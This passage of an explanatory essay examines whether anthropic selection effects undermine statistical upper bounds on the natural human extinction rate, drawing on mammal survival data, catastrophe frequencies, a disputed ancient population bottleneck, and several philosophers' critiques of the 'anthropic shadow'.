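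These comparisons make very high extinction rates implausible for a species like ours, without relying on our own survival. They cannot rule out a weakness peculiar to humans, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our large population, wide range and varied diet should make us safer than most mammals. If *Homo erectus* was our ancestor, its survival is also less independent evidence than it looks, because we could not exist unless it had survived long enough to give rise to us. The comparisons give less support to the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000 per year, because the highest mammal estimate is above it, at about 1 in 560,000.

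Most known catastrophes also occur at rates far below the strict bound. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava, occur every 20 to 30 million years. For dangerous stellar explosions, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite intervals of 100 million years or more, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives 250 to 500 million. There have been five major mass extinctions in 541 million years. Including the smaller ones brings the total to 18, or about one every 30 million years.

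Supervolcanoes come closest. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this rate exceeds their strict ceiling of 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly lower. It does exceed their looser ceiling of 1 in 87,000. However, such eruptions need not cause extinction, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could kill everyone.

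Finding a frequent and reliably lethal hazard would have refuted the bound, but failing to find one doesn't confirm it, because nobody can say how often an unknown hazard occurs. The anthropic shadow could also hide recent events of the deadliest kinds, though it matters less for catastrophes that happened hundreds of millions of years ago.

### Looking for lucky escapes

If humans had survived a high extinction rate by luck, we might expect to find traces of narrow escapes. The Toba eruption is a useful test because our existence did not require chimpanzees or orangutans to come through it unharmed. If the eruption did severe damage, we should find signs of it in their history.

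Most of the great apes show no population crash around the time of the Toba eruption, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Some African climate records show no volcanic winter, and archaeological evidence indicates that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that these records could miss a short disaster followed by a quick recovery. The ape populations are better evidence that Toba was not a near miss, but they would not help with a threat specific to humans, such as a disease.

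A more dramatic candidate appeared after the 2019 paper. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The claim does not affect the 200,000-year record, but it matters for the bound based on the whole genus *Homo*, since a lineage that came so close to extinction may have survived for 2 million years partly by luck.

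Their method, FitCoal, infers population history from how many genetic variants are rare or common, but very different histories can produce almost the same pattern. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, simulated a history with only a mild decline and applied three methods to it. Two roughly recovered that history, while FitCoal reported a sharp bottleneck that was not there. Deng, Nielsen and Song also found it odd that the original signal appeared in African populations but not in others, since the two groups shared ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

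Members of the original team have defended the result. *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared FitCoal with mushi, a program that Deng and colleagues had used to construct their alternative history. FitCoal's predictions agreed much better with ten billion simulations than mushi's did, and FitCoal recovered a simulated bottleneck that mushi missed. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), the team now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which would remove the oddity. But recovering a simulated bottleneck does not answer the complaint that FitCoal also detects bottlenecks where there were none.

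The ancestral population may not have been a single group. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (*A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, 2025) found that the data fit better if two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. They too infer a strong bottleneck, but it comes just after the separation and affects only the population that contributed about 80 per cent of our ancestry. If that is right, a crash in one population did not put the whole lineage at risk, because the other could have survived.

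The evidence for a near-extinction 900,000 years ago is weak at present. Even if it happened, it would be unclear what it implies about the extinction rate. A population of 1,280 that lasted 117,000 years may have been very lucky, or safer than its size suggests. We cannot tell which from its descendants' genomes, because a population that died out would have left no descendants to sequence.

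## Later critiques: is any correction needed?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that the survival record needs a correction and asked how large it should be, but several critics think it needs none.

Toby Crisford made the case with an imaginary planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each one may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. After a million years, the sky is still blue. Crisford argued that this gives the inhabitants no reason to think their records understate the danger, even though planets with blue skies have usually had fewer catastrophes than average. Once they have counted the catastrophes in their records, the chance of a blue sky depends only on that count and on how often a catastrophe changes the colour, not on the underlying rate, so the colour adds no information about the rate.

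The suspicion seems reasonable because it is right about one of two effects, but the two cancel exactly. If the sky is blue, the record probably contains fewer catastrophes than the true rate would normally produce, and accounting for this raises the estimated rate. But a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, which lowers the estimate by the same amount.

If extinction is different, it must be because it leaves nobody to look at the sky. Jonas Moss objected to Crisford on these grounds, arguing that we can never find ourselves in a world where we do not exist, so we should treat our existence as given and learn nothing from it.

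Crisford replied with a thought experiment about Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If you learn nothing from surviving, you should not care whether you keep the same gun for a second round or switch. Yet your chance of surviving both rounds is about 50 per cent if you keep the gun and about 0.1 per cent if you switch. Moss accepted that it was incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning about the guns but uncertain when choosing between them. Moss withdrew the objection, but remained uncomfortable with the idea that anyone could have observed their own non-existence.

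Will Howard made a similar objection in an online discussion of Thomas's paper, using the example of a jar of balls in which drawing a red one means extinction. Any player who survives to make a decision has seen no red balls, so Howard thought the player should not trust the draws. But after simulating the game, Howard found that trusting them was the best strategy.

### Jack, Jill and the factor of 5.5

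Thomas gives the most thorough version of the argument in a working paper. In the paper's example, Jack lives on Earth, where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and any eruption may end all life. Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Both know how many eruptions there have been and that none was fatal. Only Jill could have discovered that Earth's inhabitants had died out.

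Jill can clearly take the record at face value, as someone estimates a coin's bias by counting heads. Thomas argues that Jack should reach the same estimate because he has the same evidence. Each knows that both of them exist and everything that has happened on Earth. The only difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Given that both exist, the eruption rate does not affect the probability of either fact.

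The comparison would fail if Jill had searched the galaxy for a planet with survivors and then studied that one. Thomas also gives an example of this mistake, in which David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. David learns little about the diet from this, because he would have found ten centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, the diet would look much better. If there are many inhabited planets, it matters whether humanity is more like the centenarians or the young people.

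The same reasoning explains what is wrong with the factor of 5.5 in the toy model of Ćirković and colleagues. The factor correctly measures how far survivors' record is likely to fall short of the true chance when they already know that chance. But Jack is trying to work out the true chance from what he has seen.

Suppose each eruption leaves survivors one time in ten, as in the toy model, Jack's record of 11 periods contains one eruption, and the true chance of an eruption per period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Getting through 11 periods without a fatal eruption is about 281 times more probable if the chance is 1/11. Among histories without a fatal eruption, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more probable if the chance is 1/2. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11. Jack would get the same odds by counting one eruption in 11 periods and ignoring the possibility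 that an eruption leaves no survivors. Multiplying the observed frequency by 5.5 includes the factor of 3.9 but omits the factor of 281. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a test result without considering how common the condition was before the test.

### Counting the arrival of observers as evidence

Thomas finds the same mistake in the adjusted likelihood, L*, which takes as given that humanity lasted long enough to produce observers. A lineage with a low extinction rate is more likely to last that long, so the arrival of observers is itself evidence that the rate is low. We also know more than that observers arose at some point. They arose by now, and humanity is still here. The likelihood should therefore be the probability of all this at a given extinction rate:

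L** = P(T > t and S ≤ t, given μ).

To calculate it, multiply the chance that humanity survives to t by the chance that observers have arrived by then, given that it survives:

L** = e^(−μt) × F_S(t).

The first factor is the naive likelihood, L. The second, F_S(t), may be tiny, but it is the same for every extinction rate. If observers had only a one-in-a-billion chance of arriving by now, L** would be a billion times smaller than L at every rate, and the relative likelihoods would not change. The naive upper bounds of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 per year therefore need no correction.

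This is true even in the fixed-time model with a wait of 200,000 years, where L* is 1 at every extinction rate but L** is still e^(−μt). Nobody knew that observers take this long to appear until people studied fossils and archaeology. Thomas points out that this discovery, together with our existence, implies that our species survived a long and dangerous wait.

Thomas applies the same treatment to vacuum decay, where Tegmark and Bostrom had used the Earth's formation date to avoid relying on our survival. At the one-in-twenty standard, their method gave a typical time between catastrophes of at least 2.5 billion years. Using the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang instead gives at least 4.5 billion, a tighter limit from a much simpler calculation.

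The result for human extinction assumes that the extinction rate is constant, that 200,000 years is a good estimate of humanity's age, and that the time observers take to arrive does not depend on the extinction rate. Without the last assumption, F_S(t) would not cancel. The result also requires us to assign our survival a probability of e^(−μt), even though we would not be here to do so if humanity had gone extinct. The 2019 model already includes the assumptions about the rate and the arrival time. The disagreement is about whether our survival can count as evidence.

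A calculation that neither paper contains makes this clearer. Suppose we accept that the timing of observers is evidence but still take it as given that they arise at some point. The likelihood is then

P(T > t and S ≤ t, given T > S) = e^(−μt) F_S(t) ÷ P(T > S).

The divisor is the chance that a lineage ever produces observers. It falls as the extinction rate rises, so the result differs from the naive likelihood. In the fixed-time model, where all observers arrive at age τ, the divisor is e^(−μτ) and the result is e^(−μ(t−τ)). This equals L*, so including the timing makes no difference in this model.

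With a single chance step and an expected wait of 200,000 years, including the timing makes the correction larger. At the strict ceiling of 6.9 × 10^−5, the relative likelihood is one in a million with no correction, about ten in a million under L*, and about 15 in a million under this hybrid. Any observers in dangerous lineages have to arrive early, whereas those in safe lineages can arrive much later, so an arrival within 200,000 years is slight evidence that the lineage is dangerous. We recover the naive bound only if we also count the fact that observers arose at all.

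### Other planets and other observers

Philosophers have several rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you might have turned out to be. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. Thomas relies on neither, arguing that in ordinary situations people should match their beliefs to the known chances, without first deciding what someone with no idea who they were ought to think.

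Jessica Taylor showed that neither assumption produces an anthropic shadow in a simple case. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the two were equally likely beforehand. A billion people live before it, and another billion live afterwards if humanity survives. Under either assumption, someone born afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving at the lower risk and a 1 per cent chance at the higher. The assumptions give the same result because every world in which humanity survives has the same population.

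The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions can disagree if there are other inhabited planets. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, the economist Philip Trammell imagined a planet that lasts for one or two periods. Its chance of destruction after the first period is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both are equally probable at the start. For an observer in the second period, the probability of the higher risk falls from 0.5 to 0.357 under both assumptions. Lukas Finnveden added a second planet with the same unknown risk. The self-indication assumption still gave 0.357, but the self-sampling assumption gave 0.385. The self-sampling result is higher because the other planet is more likely to have been destroyed if the risk is high. That leaves fewer observers on average, so each one is a larger share of the sample.

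Trammell replied that this was not really an anthropic shadow. The self-sampling assumption favours hypotheses with fewer observers from the start, which is the basis of the "doomsday argument" that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. Some of that initial pessimism remains in the second period. Finnveden found this persuasive, but noted that a narrower reference class, such as one containing only observers at the same stage of their civilisation's history, could produce a real anthropic shadow. Crisford had also concluded that the shadow needs both many inhabited planets and a narrow reference class of this kind.

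Extending the example shows how much each condition matters. The table gives the probability of the higher risk after surviving the first period:

| Planets sharing the same risk | Self-indication | Self-sampling, all observers | Self-sampling, second-period observers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Two | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.431 |
| Very many | 0.357 | 0.413 | 0.500 |

Survival is uninformative about the risk only in the bottom right-hand corner. With very many planets, there will be second-period observers somewhere whatever the risk, so someone who could only have been one of them has no reason to be surprised. The same reasoning applies to David's search for centenarians. L* is similarly restricted to lineages that produce observers, however few such lineages there are. Crisford objected that it is hard even to define which aliens are at the "same" point in history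 as us, and Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for such a narrow reference class.

The same disagreement arises in recent work on how common life is. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, considers an outsider who telephones a sealed room and finds someone inside. Like Jack and Jill, the two can share everything they know, so it seems that they should agree about the probability of any outside event. If life has the same unknown chance of arising on each of many planets, and every value of this chance is equally probable at first, an outsider who checks one planet and finds life should raise their average estimate of the chance from 1/2 to 2/3. An inhabitant using the self-indication assumption does the same, but one using the self-sampling assumption stays at about 1/2. If there is only one planet, both inhabitants get 2/3, even though neither could have observed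 an empty one. Barlow does not think this example alone settles which inhabitant is right when there are many planets.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that an observer learns little from her own existence. They imagine a woman who knows almost nothing except that she exists. If she used a rule with effects like those of the self-indication assumption, and a prior spread over many orders of magnitude, she would be 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They think that is far too much to learn from existing. Under their own rule, with a million suitable planets, her existence is evidence only against chances so low that observers would be unlikely to arise anywhere. By the same reasoning, if a vast number of species shared one extinction rate, the existence of a single species of observers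 would be weak evidence that the rate was low.

That condition matters a great deal for the 2019 bound. Finnveden pointed out that the two assumptions agree again if each planet has its own, independent risk, and even the narrow reference class then gives 0.357. The nine million species from earlier each had an extinction rate of 8 × 10^−5 and a fixed wait of 200,000 years for observers. If nine million others with a rate of 10^−8 are added, about one of the dangerous species produces observers, compared with nearly nine million of the safe ones. Scientists who found a 200,000-year record could then be almost certain that their species was safe.

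Human extinction is probably closer to this case. Our risk depends on the Earth's volcanoes and on our own numbers, range and diet, which a species elsewhere would not share. Some of the risk may be common to all species, so a small anthropic shadow could remain for anyone who accepts the narrow reference class. Vacuum decay is a better candidate for a real shadow, since its rate would presumably be the same everywhere.

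### Turchin's defence of the shadow

Turchin and two anonymous coauthors give the most detailed defence of the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022). They accept that the self-indication assumption rules out extreme cases, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, but think a weaker shadow survives, perhaps of one order of magnitude. Their main concern, which the 2019 bound does not cover, is that the Earth's climate may have stayed habitable by luck and could be easier for humans to upset than its history suggests.

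Turchin argues that lucky planets may outnumber safe ones. Suppose 10,000 planets each have a 1 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, while ten planets are certain to avoid it. About 100 of the risky planets survive, so a survivor is ten times as likely to live on a risky planet as on a safe one. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that survival is uninformative. Risky planets outnumbered safe ones by a thousand to one at the start but by only ten to one among the survivors, and the remaining imbalance comes from the prior rather than from a selection effect.

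Turchin also criticises the 2019 paper's definition of an observer, arguing that only someone able to understand the anthropic shadow should count. Such people have existed for about 50 years, so on this view there were no early observers. But the 2019 correction depends on whether observers could have arrived early, and their late arrival in our own history does not show that they couldn't have. A stricter definition makes an early arrival less probable, which would weaken the bound under L* but not under L**, where F_S(t) cancels however small it is.

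Turchin also suggests that intelligence may be more likely to evolve in an unstable world, because it helps a species adapt to a changing climate. This is more troublesome for L**, because if the same instability also made extinction more likely, F_S(t) would rise with the extinction rate and would no longer cancel. Suppose observers were a hundred times more likely to have arrived by now at the high rates the bound excludes than at very low ones. The strict ceiling would then rise from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 11,000 per year, and the one-in-ten ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 29,000. But if sparse populations are both slow to produce observers and easy to wipe out, the dependence could run the other way, and the naive ceilings would then be too high.
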